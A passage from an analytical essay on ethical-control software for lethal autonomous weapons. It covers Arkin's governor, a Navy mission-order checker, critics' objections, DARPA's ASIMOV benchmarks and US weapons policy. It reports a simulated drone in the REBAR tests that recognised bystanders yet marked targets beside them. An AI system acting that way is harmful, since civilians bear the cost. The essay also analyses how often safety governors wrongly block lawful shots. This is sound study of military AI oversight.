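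The two designs also involve humans at different points. Arkin's operators accept responsibility before the mission and can override the governor during it. In the Navy project, a commander approves the whole order, which can include checkpoints where the robot must ask for permission. Brutzman and colleagues insist on human supervision of any unmanned system that could use lethal force, but they allow authorisation to be given either in real time or in advance and stored in the robot's memory. The choice matters a great deal if the enemy jams the link, because a robot that needs live authorisation can't attack, while one with stored authorisation still can. That robot would rely on its own identification of the target, with only the constraints in its orders to stop it, which is the situation Arkin's governor was designed for.

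The Navy researchers have sometimes overstated the difference between the two approaches. In 2013 they grouped Georgia Tech's work with efforts to build computer models of moral reasoning that did not yet exist, and presented their own method as feasible with existing technology. But Georgia Tech's prototype governor also ran on ordinary logic. A force could use a checked order to define the mission and a governor to vet each attack.

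### How far the project got

CRUSER, the school's consortium for robotics research and education, supported the project for years. In March 2019 the school also began a year of joint research with Raytheon, the missile manufacturer, under a cooperative research and development agreement. Raytheon's missile division funded that year's work, in which the researchers worked out the method across all four public missions, which the team had picked as stand-ins for classified ones. One of the division's engineers co-wrote the final report, and more than thirty of its staff contributed comments.

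In the final report, Brutzman and colleagues rated the method as more mature than before the project, using the "technology readiness level" scale. The team had shown a simulated version of the sailor mission in which a human steps through the order at a computer. But the simulator needed an upgrade to support orders in the current version of AVCL, and the researchers wrote that they still needed to demonstrate the method on all the missions.

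They hadn't tried it at sea either. The 2020 report recommended field experiments. A year later, in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, a summary of follow-on work for CRUSER, Brutzman and Blais (2021) wrote that they were still "building to perform field experimentation". No public record shows a robot at sea carrying out one of these checked orders with its ethical constraints.

The team planned to promote adoption by briefing PMS 406, the Navy's programme office for unmanned maritime systems, and wanted to get ethical control into the common software standards the Navy was writing for those vehicles. It also proposed that robots qualify for missions much as sailors do, beginning with rescues close to the ship and ending with lethal missions against an enemy who uses deception. The researchers briefed a naval working group on unmanned vehicles in March 2020 and prepared a presentation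 for an undersea warfare conference that September. Their public list of briefings doesn't include one to PMS 406.

The school releases all the work as open source, with no restrictions on use. Brutzman argues that ethical control has to work on many different systems, so nobody should own its basic concepts. Any navy or company can adopt the software for free, though this leaves no company with an exclusive product to sell.

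The software has had some use in teaching. In October 2022 Brutzman (2022) saved *SailorOverboard.xml* as a template for a course at the school on networked unmanned systems. Public activity seems to have slowed since then. The project's website gives its last update as March 2024, and as of July 2025 Brutzman had not changed one of the main mission folders for about three years.

On the scale from funded to used, the project reached "demonstrated", and only in simulation, which is as far as Arkin's governor got. Yet the Navy project avoided several obstacles that might explain why the governor got no further. Its researchers worked at a Navy school alongside students on active duty, and a retired rear admiral helped to lead the agreement with Raytheon. The researchers wrote orders in naval terms, used the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as their controlling reference, and left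 authority over lethal force with commanders. If the main problem were that outsiders design software that doesn't fit how armed forces work, this project should have gone further than the governor.

The project is an imperfect test of whether the Navy would adopt such software, though. The team hadn't finished the part that looks for missing ethical constraints, so there is no sign that the Navy turned down a complete product. The school also doesn't decide what goes on the Navy's robots, despite its access to officers. It needed another part of the Navy to write a requirement for the software, and none is known to have done so.

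## Technical reasons a military customer may decline

A programme office considering Arkin's governor or the Navy's order checker would have technical reasons to hesitate, most of which critics had set out by 2015. The worries about perception and mistaken refusals are still serious, but a mathematical proof that critics sometimes cite against the governor is a weak objection.

### Recognising people and objects

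In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), the roboticist Noel Sharkey called Arkin's governor a "back-end system" because it relies entirely on information from other systems that nobody had yet built. He thought robots lacked the sensors to separate civilians from combatants or to recognise someone who was wounded or surrendering. They also lacked a definition of "civilian" that a programmer could turn into code, since the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian only as someone who isn't a combatant. Even with good sensors, they would lack the common sense to interpret the data. The Israeli Harpy, for example, dives onto radars that its database doesn't list as friendly, but it can't distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school.

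Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argues that a robot could not tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, because doing so requires understanding the person's intentions.

Machines have since become much better at finding military equipment. In Ukraine, software now recognises targets in combat from an average of 1 kilometre, up from 300 metres, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. It can also detect some decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, though it needs constant updates as the enemy adapts. But Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times for *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because of camouflage. His company leaves the final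 decision to strike to a human operator.

For ethical-control software, the important error rate is how often a system mistakes a bus for a tank or a farmer for a soldier, because missing a tank is a military problem rather than a legal one. Some recent tests can't measure that rate. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) merged cars, buses, tanks and military trucks into one "vehicle" class, so mistaking a bus for a tank would not lower a model's score. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) used 15 classes of vehicle, all of them military. The camouflage in its photographs generally left the vehicles visible but hid the details that distinguish one type from another.

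Inaccurate confidence scores may be a bigger problem for the governor than poor target recognition. The governor holds fire when λ, the robot's certainty about a target, is too low, so a robot that is unsure is fairly safe. But in 2021 a US Air Force general described an experimental targeting AI that was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 per cent confidence. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the governor would have accepted its identifications, and about three in four would have been wrong. The general blamed the training data. Newer models may well do better, but a buyer would need evidence that both their target labels and their confidence scores are reliable in combat.

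The best reply to Sharkey is that an autonomous weapon already depends on its perception to choose targets. If that perception is too poor for a governor to rely on, it is also too poor to justify firing, so the objection applies to the whole weapon. Some forces may have used such weapons anyway. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that drones Ukraine tested around mid-2024 killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) describes a Russian drone that reportedly selected and hit a petrol station by itself that July. A force willing to use such weapons can't consistently reject a governor on the ground that machine perception is poor.

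This reply only partly answers the objection, because a governor has to recognise more than the weapon does. A drone that can recognise only tanks can still hunt them. To protect a taxi beside the tank, the governor must also recognise the taxi and detect whether anyone is in it. The objection therefore remains strong for attacks on people and for fighting in towns, but it is much weaker for submarines in deep water, or for what Matviyuk calls "massive offensive operations", where the targets aren't camouflaged.

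### The Minab strike and outdated records

Even perfect sensors wouldn't help a rule check that relied on a wrong database entry. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit an elementary school in the city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images showed that walls and separate entrances had long divided it from the base, and an analyst reportedly noticed changes at the site in 2019. But the analyst recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, and that database still listed a military site.

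No report suggests that the planners used a governor like Arkin's, but such software could have followed every rule correctly and still permitted this strike. Its list of evidence would have described the target as a military facility. The database contained no school there, so a ban on attacking schools would not have applied, and the estimate of civilian harm would have started from the same mistake.

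People disagree about what part AI played in the Iran school strike. The US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and suggests targets. Pentagon investigators found that some staff had relied on Maven too heavily and expected it to flag outdated intelligence, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and others familiar with the campaign, who blamed the people who maintain the target lists. Nothing published so far establishes that an AI system chose the school. The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November (O'Connor, 2026, *How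 Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

On either account, more software might have helped. Albergotti points out that an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have revealed the school. Targeting experts have suggested automatic checks against public sites such as Google Maps, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, and Palantir has reportedly built a tool since the strike to recheck the intelligence behind a target. These checks could catch factual mistakes that Arkin's λ doesn't cover, because the mistakes are in a database and not in what the robot sees. A designer could add a rule that blocks any attack on a fixed site if newer images or a public map contradict the site's record in the database.

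The Minab strike is therefore a good reason to refuse a governor that does not verify its data, but not to refuse all automatic checking. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He warned that AI that merely copies existing military practice can make the same kind of error faster.

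### Weighing civilian deaths against military advantage

Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is how to reduce the damage from a given attack by choosing a suitable weapon and aiming it well. The US military already had a program for this, called bugsplat. The hard problem is whether to attack at all. In Sharkey's example, 200 children are at a school near the target, and the software finds a bomb that would kill 50 of them instead of all of them, but that doesn't settle whether the target is worth the lives of 50 children.

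Arkin's routine leaves the harder problem to people, who must set beforehand the target's necessity score and the harm it allows. A defender of the governor can argue that a commander should make this judgement and the software should hold the weapon to it. Musandu (2014), an independent researcher who proposed a rival design, goes further and leaves both military necessity and the overall judgement of proportionality to whoever deploys the weapon.

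A judgement made before the mission can go out of date during it. A bridge might deserve a score of 5 while an enemy column is heading towards it and a 1 once the column has crossed. Unless someone changes the score, the governor will keep allowing heavy civilian losses for a bridge that no longer matters. Fleischman (2015) makes the broader complaint in *Just say "no!" to lethal autonomous robotic weapons* that combat changes too quickly for any closed set of rules, and cites other scholars who concluded that a complete system would need a "God's eye view" of the situation.

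A system would need something like that view to determine that an attack is right, but much less to stop some wrong attacks. A cap of five expected civilian deaths would block a strike expected to kill fifty, without anyone having to work out the target's exact military value. But the cap would also allow a strike expected to kill five civilians to get one rifleman, which may well be disproportionate. Sharkey's objection succeeds against software that would replace the commander's judgement. For a cap, it shows only that permission from the software isn't legal clearance, though a customer might reasonably worry that crews would treat it as such.

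### The halting problem

Fleischman also cites a mathematical result against the governor. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) presents it through a story about a railway switch. A known villainess, who says she has repented, writes the software that will control the switch and hands over the source code. A robot must detain her if any input could make the software send a trolley towards some workers, and must release her otherwise. The code determines the right answer, but no robot can be certain of finding it in every such case.

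The theorem behind the story says that no algorithm can always solve the following problem:

Given a program A, an instruction i in A, and a number c such that A stops within c·n + c steps on every n-bit input, the problem is to decide whether any input makes A carry out i.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's halting problem. No algorithm can decide, for every program B and input y, whether B eventually stops when it runs on y. Take any B and y, and write a new program A that works as follows:

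1. Read an input and count its bits, n.
2. Simulate the first n steps of B running on y.
3. If B stops within those steps, go to instruction i and stop there.
4. If it doesn't, stop at a different instruction.

A always finishes promptly because it simulates only n steps of B, where n is the length of A's input. Given a long enough input, A will reach instruction i if and only if B eventually stops. An algorithm that could always determine whether A can reach i would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

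So no navy can have an inspection program that takes any supplier's code and always determines whether some input would trigger a hidden "fire" instruction. In the paper's own military example of such inspection, drones land on suspicious cars, examine the software driving them and use deadly force if the software is malicious.

Arkin's governor works through a limited list, so it doesn't have to solve the kind of problem the theorem covers, which concerns every possible program and inputs of unlimited length. Its permission rule needs at most one check for each obligation and prohibition, and its search for a weapon and a release position also ends, provided the list of positions is finite.

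Engineers can also prove properties of a particular program, even though no method works for every program. Dennis and Fisher describe ETHAN, an experimental system for making ethical decisions that was tested on cases involving unmanned aircraft. Its developers used model checking, an exhaustive search of the states a program can reach, to verify that ETHAN chose a plan that broke an ethical principle only when every other option was worse. Englert and colleagues themselves want manufacturers to supply a computer-checkable proof that their software meets its specification. They do not settle whether the cases that defeat an algorithm are rare and artificial.

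A proof of this kind could show that a governor blocks every attack on anything labelled "hospital", but not that every hospital gets the label. That limit is part of the perception problem, and a customer would still be wrong to reject a bounded rule checker because of the halting problem.

### Delay

Arkin described the governor as a bottleneck. Musandu replied that a bottleneck is the last thing anyone would want on a lethal autonomous weapon, because combat depends so much on acting before the enemy does. American doctrine has since emphasized speed even more. According to NDTV, the targeting doctrine the Pentagon revised in April 2026 expects AI to shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle".

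An ordinary computer can test a few hundred true-or-false conditions in far less than a thousandth of a second, so the logic itself adds almost no delay. The delays come from gathering evidence, as when the robot flies around for a better view, or from waiting for two people to authorise an override. Designs that simulate the consequences of each action take longer, and Dennis and Fisher found that most of the systems they surveyed involved some compromise on working in real time.

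How much a delay matters depends on the target. Reviewers normally look over a building on a target list 24 to 48 hours before the strike, according to Albergotti, so a ten-minute check would matter little. A ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, so delay is a serious objection in that case.

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes, acting in haste, shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Fleischman traces the error partly to a tracking label that had recently belonged to a fighter coming in to land. Once the label was reassigned to the airliner, the crew could mistake a climbing passenger jet for a descending attacker. A governor that read the same label might have made the same mistake faster.

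### An enemy who knows the rules

Arkin's simulated aircraft won't bomb soldiers in a cemetery, so an enemy who learned this could use cemeteries for shelter. The enemy might also protect missile launchers by parking them beside a hospital, or an ammunition truck by painting a red cross on it. The law of armed conflict forbids these tricks. It also allows a hospital to lose its protection if the enemy fights from it, but a simple ban on damaging hospitals doesn't include that exception.

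The best reply to this objection is that soldiers under strict rules of engagement have the same problem. But a soldier may notice the pattern after the enemy hides in a second cemetery, while every copy of the software will react in the same way until somebody updates it. Keeping the rules secret would help for a while, but an enemy who captured a drone could take it apart and decompile its program, which Musandu considers the only way to find out whether a weapon complies with the law. Under Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, which Englert and colleagues mention, a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A governor doesn't meet that standard if an enemy can use its list of protected places to choose where to hide.

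An enemy can also try to fool the sensors. *VFACamou* (2026) presents a computer-designed camouflage for people that significantly reduced detection in tests on eight object detectors. Musandu warns of "induced attacks", in which deception makes the weapon fire when it shouldn't. Such attacks would be worse for civilians, but an enemy could try them on any autonomous weapon, with or without a governor.

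The risk that enemies will exploit the software's rules is a reason to write those rules carefully and keep changing them. The objection is strongest against bans that are stricter than the law, because they protect enemies whom a human crew could lawfully attack. Where the law would forbid the shot, the software gives the enemy no more protection than a law-abiding crew would.

### Mistaken refusals

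Musandu also complains that the governor may become a "choke" that blocks so many legitimate attacks that the weapon is no longer worth having. Even a fairly accurate program could have this problem. In a hypothetical example, a weapon proposes 1,000 shots, of which 20 are unlawful. If the software blocks 95 per cent of the unlawful shots and 5 per cent of the lawful ones, it stops 19 unlawful shots and 49 lawful ones, so about 72 per cent of its refusals are mistaken.

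This happens because lawful shots are so much more common that a small error rate among them produces more refusals than a high success rate among the unlawful ones. If p is the share of proposed shots that are unlawful, c the share of those that the software catches, and f the share of lawful shots that it wrongly stops, then:

Mistaken share of refusals = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + cp]

The table changes one rate at a time, with shots rounded to whole numbers:

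| Case, per 1,000 proposed shots | Unlawful shots stopped | Lawful shots stopped | Refusals that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 19 | 49 | 72% |
| Software catches 99% of unlawful shots | 20 | 49 | 71% |
| Software wrongly stops 1% of lawful shots | 19 | 10 | 34% |
| Software wrongly stops 0.1% of lawful shots | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 100 of the shots are unlawful | 95 | 45 | 32% |
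| 2 of the shots are unlawful | 2 | 50 | 96% |

The share of refusals that are correct depends heavily on how often the software wrongly stops lawful shots, and barely on how many unlawful ones it catches. In the original example, it has to wrongly stop fewer than about 1.9 per cent of lawful shots before most of its refusals are correct. The last row is awkward for anyone selling the software, because the more careful a force already is, the larger the share of refusals that will be mistaken. Its crews might start overriding the software out of habit.

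The example also favours the software because it assumes a catch rate of 95 per cent whatever made the shot unlawful. Suppose that 15 of the 20 unlawful shots happen because the weapon's cameras mistake civilians for soldiers. A governor that uses the same cameras would probably miss all 15. If it caught 95 per cent of the other five, it would stop about five unlawful shots and block 49 lawful ones, so about 91 per cent of its refusals would be mistaken. A separate sensor or an independent source of data would therefore help more than extra rules.

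The software could still be useful on some weapons. In the original example, it cuts unlawful shots from 20 to one but also blocks 49 lawful ones. Many commanders might accept that for a drone that can circle and try again a few minutes later. On a gun that is a ship's last defence, blocking the same 5 per cent of lawful shots would mean not firing at one incoming missile in twenty. A customer would want to know the real error rates for its weapon before deciding, but there is no accepted way to measure them.

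## The lack of an accepted test

A service can require a missile to hit a target 40 kilometres away nine times out of ten, because testers can fire the missile and count the hits. A requirement to block unlawful attacks is much harder to test. Somebody must first decide which attacks to try, which of them the software should block and how many mistakes are tolerable. Until then, one supplier could advertise 99 per cent accuracy on tanks in an empty desert and another 90 per cent in a crowded market, and the buyer couldn't tell which product was better. Testers would have no standard for failing either product, so a programme manager would have little reason to refuse payment.

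Some ethical-control software can be tested directly. Testers can send a drone towards a no-strike zone a thousand times and count how often it would have fired inside. They can plant errors in mission orders and see how many the Navy's checker finds. Testing is harder when software has to recognise people or weigh civilian harm, because the right answer may be in dispute. In Arkin's convoy scenario, two competent military lawyers could disagree about whether attacking the convoy was worth the lives of the people in the taxi, and a test would have to count one of their answers as wrong.

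Written principles don't resolve such disagreements. In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) catalogued the risks a force should consider before it hands a decision to a machine. They describe this in their subtitle as only a "first step" towards engineering requirements.

### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

In January 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, invited companies and universities to build the missing test through a programme called Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV). The programme funds benchmarks that measure how ethically difficult a task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. It doesn't build weapons or the software that controls them.

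The solicitation, DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), is modelled on technology readiness levels, a scale engineers have used since the 1970s to describe how mature a technology is. DARPA wanted a similar scale for ethics, called "autonomy readiness levels", so that a tester could describe a weapon as, say, "Responsible level 5" and "Equitable level 8". The labels come from the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, under which a system should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

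The solicitation also defines common terms. A "reference" is the set of measures for a whole class of systems, in this case autonomous weapons. An "instance" is one scenario, such as finding a ground target from the air, and an "approach" is the software under test. DARPA compares the reference to the parts of the US electrical code that apply to wiring a factory. It chose lethal weapons because they place the highest demands on any ethical benchmark, but it left the complete set of levels and any formal standard to later programmes.

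Each contractor had to break the five principles into things a computer can record during a simulated mission. DARPA's examples include whether the weapon checked its no-strike list, its estimate of collateral damage and whether another target was available. Testers need access to the software's internals to record these, through what DARPA calls "test ports". Arkin's governor would suit this testing because it already lists the constraints that each shot would violate. A supplier that keeps its software secret would have to give testers that access.

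DARPA planned two phases of 12 months each. In the first, contractors would build a simulator, try their benchmarks on existing software and set thresholds for the lower readiness levels. DARPA could then drop some of them. The second phase would add harder scenarios, such as an enemy who uses deception or rules of engagement that change mid-mission, and set thresholds for the higher levels. Government evaluators might also collect data from real sensors to compare with the simulations. They would judge the benchmarks themselves on three measures:

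| Measure | What it counts | Phase 1 target | Phase 2 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of test cases the benchmark can score accurately | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | Share of trials in which it returns the correct level | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | Inputs in the full benchmark, divided by inputs in a reduced version that still works | None | Undecided |

Compactness matters because a test with hundreds of inputs may be too expensive to run. If a benchmark with 100 inputs still works with 40, its compactness is 2.5. But the reduced version has to keep only 90 per cent of the coverage reached in the first phase. A contractor that had barely met the first phase's target of 80 per cent could therefore deliver a reduced test covering 72 per cent of cases, below the 95 per cent DARPA wanted from the second phase.

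A benchmark can give consistent scores that are wrong. In DARPA's illustration of repeatability, evaluators run 50 slightly different versions of a scenario, 30 of them return the same score, and repeatability is 60 per cent. By that measure, a benchmark that rated every weapon at level 5 would get 100 per cent. The formal definition avoids this by requiring the *correct* level, but then somebody has to know what that level is. DARPA's plan relies on people for that, including the government evaluators and a separate group of advisers on ethics, law and society.

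A test of ethical-control software could still work if it relied on human judgement to decide the right answers, as medical boards do. But examiners have to agree on those answers before the test is given, and DARPA was funding a method of scoring answers while many of the right ones were still undecided.

### The seven contracts

DARPA (2024) named seven contractors that December: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, the RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales (UNSW). The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

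CoVar, a Virginia company that develops AI for the Pentagon, won a contract for measuring ethical behaviour. The Air Force Research Laboratory awarded it on DARPA's behalf, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*. The official award notice, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gives the contract's value as $7,995,555 with all options included. It could therefore be worth more than 26 times Arkin's grant for software to produce ethical behaviour.

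CoVar's method, GEARS, turns a scenario and the commander's intent into a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts such as "the truck is beside the school". The software then derives an "ethical challenge rating" from the graph. In its press release, CoVar (2024) promised "a new mathematics of ethics" but gave no formula.

Saab and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are developing a framework called RESPECT, in which a language model helps change a scenario in small steps while testers watch how the weapon's behaviour changes. Saab compares this to adaptive testing, in which each question depends on how the candidate did on the last. If a drone correctly holds fire with a civilian 20 metres from the target, such a test might move the civilian to 40 metres and then 60, to find the distance at which the drone would fire.

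The UNSW team, led by Deane-Peter Baker of UNSW Canberra, includes computer scientists, lawyers and psychologists. It works with Arizona State University on "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems". Baker told ASU News (*ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*, 2025) that international discussion had so far stayed "at a level of generality", whereas this project would evaluate particular systems.

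The software company Kitware received $3.9 million and planned to break military values down into observable behaviours, then test a system in hundreds of synthetic scenarios (Kitware, 2024). Its partners include the University of Pennsylvania and Duality AI, whose Falcon simulator CoVar also uses. Sharing a simulator should make the two companies' results easier to compare, but any flaw in how it depicts civilians could affect both.

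### A drone that saw bystanders and ignored them

The most detailed published result is *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), which almost certainly comes from Kitware's project. Its acknowledgements mention DARPA but not ASIMOV, but Kitware's lead investigator co-wrote it and it uses the programme's readiness levels and test ports. *REBAR* divides the five principles into 43 attributes, 121 behaviours and 135 observables. In each simulated run, the drone either achieves an observable or fails it.

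Each observable has a difficulty from 0 to 100. In the example for recognising vehicles, it depends on the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude. Each condition gets its own rating, and the lowest becomes the rating for the run. If light rain rates 20 and slightly thicker fog rates 30, the run rates 20, even if the other conditions are harder.

The rule avoids overstating success, because one bad condition isn't enough to give a drone a high rating, but it works less well for failure. If the drone misses a vehicle in the thickest fog at noon on a dry day, the dry weather and good light set the difficulty at 10, and the result looks like failure at an easy task.

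To score a broader attribute, the software takes the lowest difficulty among the parts that the drone passed. It also reports a "confidence" figure, the share of observables that the drone achieved. Diller and colleagues give an example with three observables, rated 30, 80 and 50:

| Run | Result | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passes all three | 30 | 100% |
| 2 | Fails the one rated 30 | 50 | 67% |
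| Average | | 40 | 83% |

Failing the easiest part raised the drone's final score to 40, from the 30 it would have received for passing everything in both runs. Diller and colleagues chose this method because it tracks successes and failures separately, and the failure does show up as lower confidence. But a buyer who asked only for "readiness level 40" would accept this drone and reject one that had passed everything. A usable requirement would also have to set a minimum confidence.

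Diller and colleagues tried the benchmark on a simulated quadrotor that searches for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and reports it. They ran 215 set-ups that varied the number and distance of civilians. The drone was good at recognising bystanders, enemies and objects, and it usually accomplished its mission. But it did badly at holding back from marking targets near bystanders, even in easy set-ups. They concluded that nobody should deploy the drone where civilians are likely to be.

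This result is useful to anyone who wants to sell an ethics module, because the drone detected what it needed to but misused the information, and a governor is meant to control how the information is used. An engineer could add a rule against marking targets near bystanders and repeat the same 215 set-ups. The difference in scores would show how much the module helps, and any drop in completed missions would show how much it hinders the drone's work. Diller and colleagues tested only one drone program, but they plan to evaluate others.

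The scores are still a long way from an accepted standard. Users can edit the difficulty tables, so one service's 40 might be another's 60. The vehicle example also counts fog and rain as ethical difficulty, although fog makes a target harder to see without making the decision to attack it morally harder. DARPA said it wanted to measure how weapons reason about such decisions. REBAR can partly separate perception from reasoning by giving the drone perfect information about nearby objects, so any remaining mistakes come from its reasoning. Diller and colleagues acknowledge that no simulation can show whether a physical kill switch works or whether the hardware resists tampering.

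### Adding up different values

A buyer may also want to know whether a weapon suits one mission better than another, which can mean combining scores for quite different things. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) study how to weight such scores in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, a paper from UNSW Canberra that had Pentagon funding but does not mention ASIMOV. They assume that acceptable measures already exist for each ethical value.

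In their invented example, a weapon gets average marks for force protection, which stands for the military advantage of engaging, and for proportionality:

| | Force protection | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 15 | 4 |
| Scenario 2 | 8 | 10 |

Let w be the weight on force protection, which leaves 1 − w for proportionality. The totals are:

Scenario 1 = 15w + 4(1 − w)

Scenario 2 = 8w + 10(1 − w)

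The weapon looks equally suited to both scenarios when the weight, w, is 6/13, or about 0.46. A higher w makes it look better suited to scenario 1, and a lower w to scenario 2. Akay and colleagues compare three ways of calculating the weight, which give 0.54, 0.50 and 0.07. The first two favour scenario 1 and the third favours scenario 2.

All three methods set the weights without a commander directly stating how much civilian harm should count. Two calculate them from how much the marks vary across simulated situations. The third also uses an expert's forecast of that variation, and gives more weight to whichever value had the less accurate forecast. It gives proportionality 93 per cent of the weight because the expert's forecast for it was further off, regardless of how much the expert cares about civilians. Akay and colleagues assume that the decision-maker has already built any such priorities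 into the marks.

The method that produced 0.54 also seems to do the opposite of what Akay and colleagues intended. They argue that a value should count for less if it varies by a similar amount in both scenarios, but their formula uses entropy, a measure of evenness, and so gives such a value more weight. If they had used one minus the entropy, force protection would have got about 0.38 and scenario 2 would have come first.

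A detail of the formula that few commanders would examine can therefore determine which mission the weapon appears fit for. A buyer could avoid much of the trouble by setting a separate minimum for each value, so that a high score for force protection couldn't make up for a low one on proportionality, but somebody would still have to choose the minimums. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which sets out a benchmark for language models in military decision-making, calls such tests necessary but insufficient, partly because they can't resolve disputes about moral responsibility and lawful military action.

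Another option is to test the person who uses the weapon. DVIDS's *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) describes training software that West Point, the US Army's academy, has been trying out. The software scores the ethics of a commander's decisions about using autonomous weapons. Testing the commander fits US policy, which requires human judgement over the use of force. But a high-scoring commander could still send out a drone that marks targets beside bystanders, so a buyer would need to test the drone too.

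### ASIMOV in 2026

CoVar's contract dates from October 2024, so the 24-month programme would have finished around the end of 2026 if it kept to schedule. DARPA's *ASIMOV* programme page mentions no results, cut or handover. No public record shows which contractors reached the second phase, or that any test organisation has adopted one of the benchmarks.

The lack of published results may be partly deliberate. The solicitation expected contractors to need DARPA's permission before publishing, because results could reveal how military systems perform. In its December 2024 announcement, however, DARPA promised that the work would be public and said it intended to make the eventual tools available to everyone. *REBAR* was approved for public release, so at least some results can be published.

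ASIMOV also had a better transition plan than Arkin's project. Its intended users were the Pentagon's developmental and operational testers, and it put some of them on the team that would evaluate the benchmarks. They were also supposed to help set the compactness target. Whether the testers can take over the finished product depends on how many there are and how much time they have.

### Who would run the tests

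Even a finished benchmark needs people to run it. Diller and colleagues describe breaking down the principles and interpreting the simulator's records as highly labour-intensive, and the work requires people who understand both robotics and the military task. Some of it might have to be repeated each time the weapon's software or rules are updated.

The Pentagon reduced its operational test office in 2025. A report by the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, has since recommended restoring test capacity. In *Women, Peace and Security Frameworks Must Apply to Defense AI*, Whelan and Frant (2026) describe that capacity as "gutted by recent cuts", but object that the report doesn't define what the testers should test and that its examples of failure are all technical. Testing ethical performance would require both a benchmark that defines it and enough staff to run the tests.

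Operational testing continues despite the reduction, since the services have their own test organisations and the central office mainly oversees their work. The office's loss of capacity matters most for new kinds of test. Testers know how to check a missile's range and may need little help from the centre. For an ethics module, somebody independent would have to approve the scenarios and question the supplier's scores, and a smaller office has fewer people to do this. Developers might then test their own products against scenarios they chose themselves.

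Reviewers are also getting less time. In autumn 2026, a Pentagon memo on counter-drone weapons limited repeated safety reviews and set an expectation that legal reviews would generally take no more than 10 days.

There is a strong case for approving defences against attack drones quickly. Drones can kill soldiers and civilians while a defence awaits approval, and their designs change so fast that a late weapon may be useless. The targets usually carry no people, which removes the hardest problems of distinction, though a defender could still hit a passenger aircraft by mistake or drop wreckage on a street. Reviewing an unchanged gun again because it is mounted on a different truck would probably protect nobody.

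The worry is that a weapon may have changed in ways that are hard to see. A software update may alter what the gun recognises as a drone while the gun itself stays the same, and an earlier safety review doesn't show that the new version is safe. Ten days may be enough for a lawyer to read good test results, but it is unlikely to be enough to commission tests if nobody has run them, so the lawyer would have to rely heavily on the supplier's account. Similar deadlines would be riskier for weapons that attack people, because the lawyer would need much more evidence about civilians.

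An accepted benchmark could make careful testing compatible with short reviews. A supplier could submit scores from a standard set of scenarios, and the lawyer could spend the 10 days on the scenarios the software failed. Without a benchmark, reviewers have another piece of software to understand and no agreed score to judge it by, so a programme manager with a deadline has a practical reason to leave out the ethics module.

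## Procurement without a requirement or a settled rule

No published American rule requires an autonomous weapon to have an ethics module. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, comes closest. It covers the design, purchase, testing and use of weapons with autonomous functions, but lets each programme choose its own safeguards. President Donald Trump ordered a new version in June 2026, but the Pentagon had not published one by 5 December.

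### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's best-known requirement is for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the US government has deliberately not fixed what "appropriate" means. A 2018 government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service calls it a "flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons, and even between functions of the same weapon.

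Most of the other duties in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive's current public text, concern how the weapon is tested and what people must do. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Operators must be able to understand the controls and switch functions on and off. Lawyers must review the weapon, and the people who authorise or operate it must follow the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. The directive does not call for a governor, which would build some of those rules into the weapon itself.

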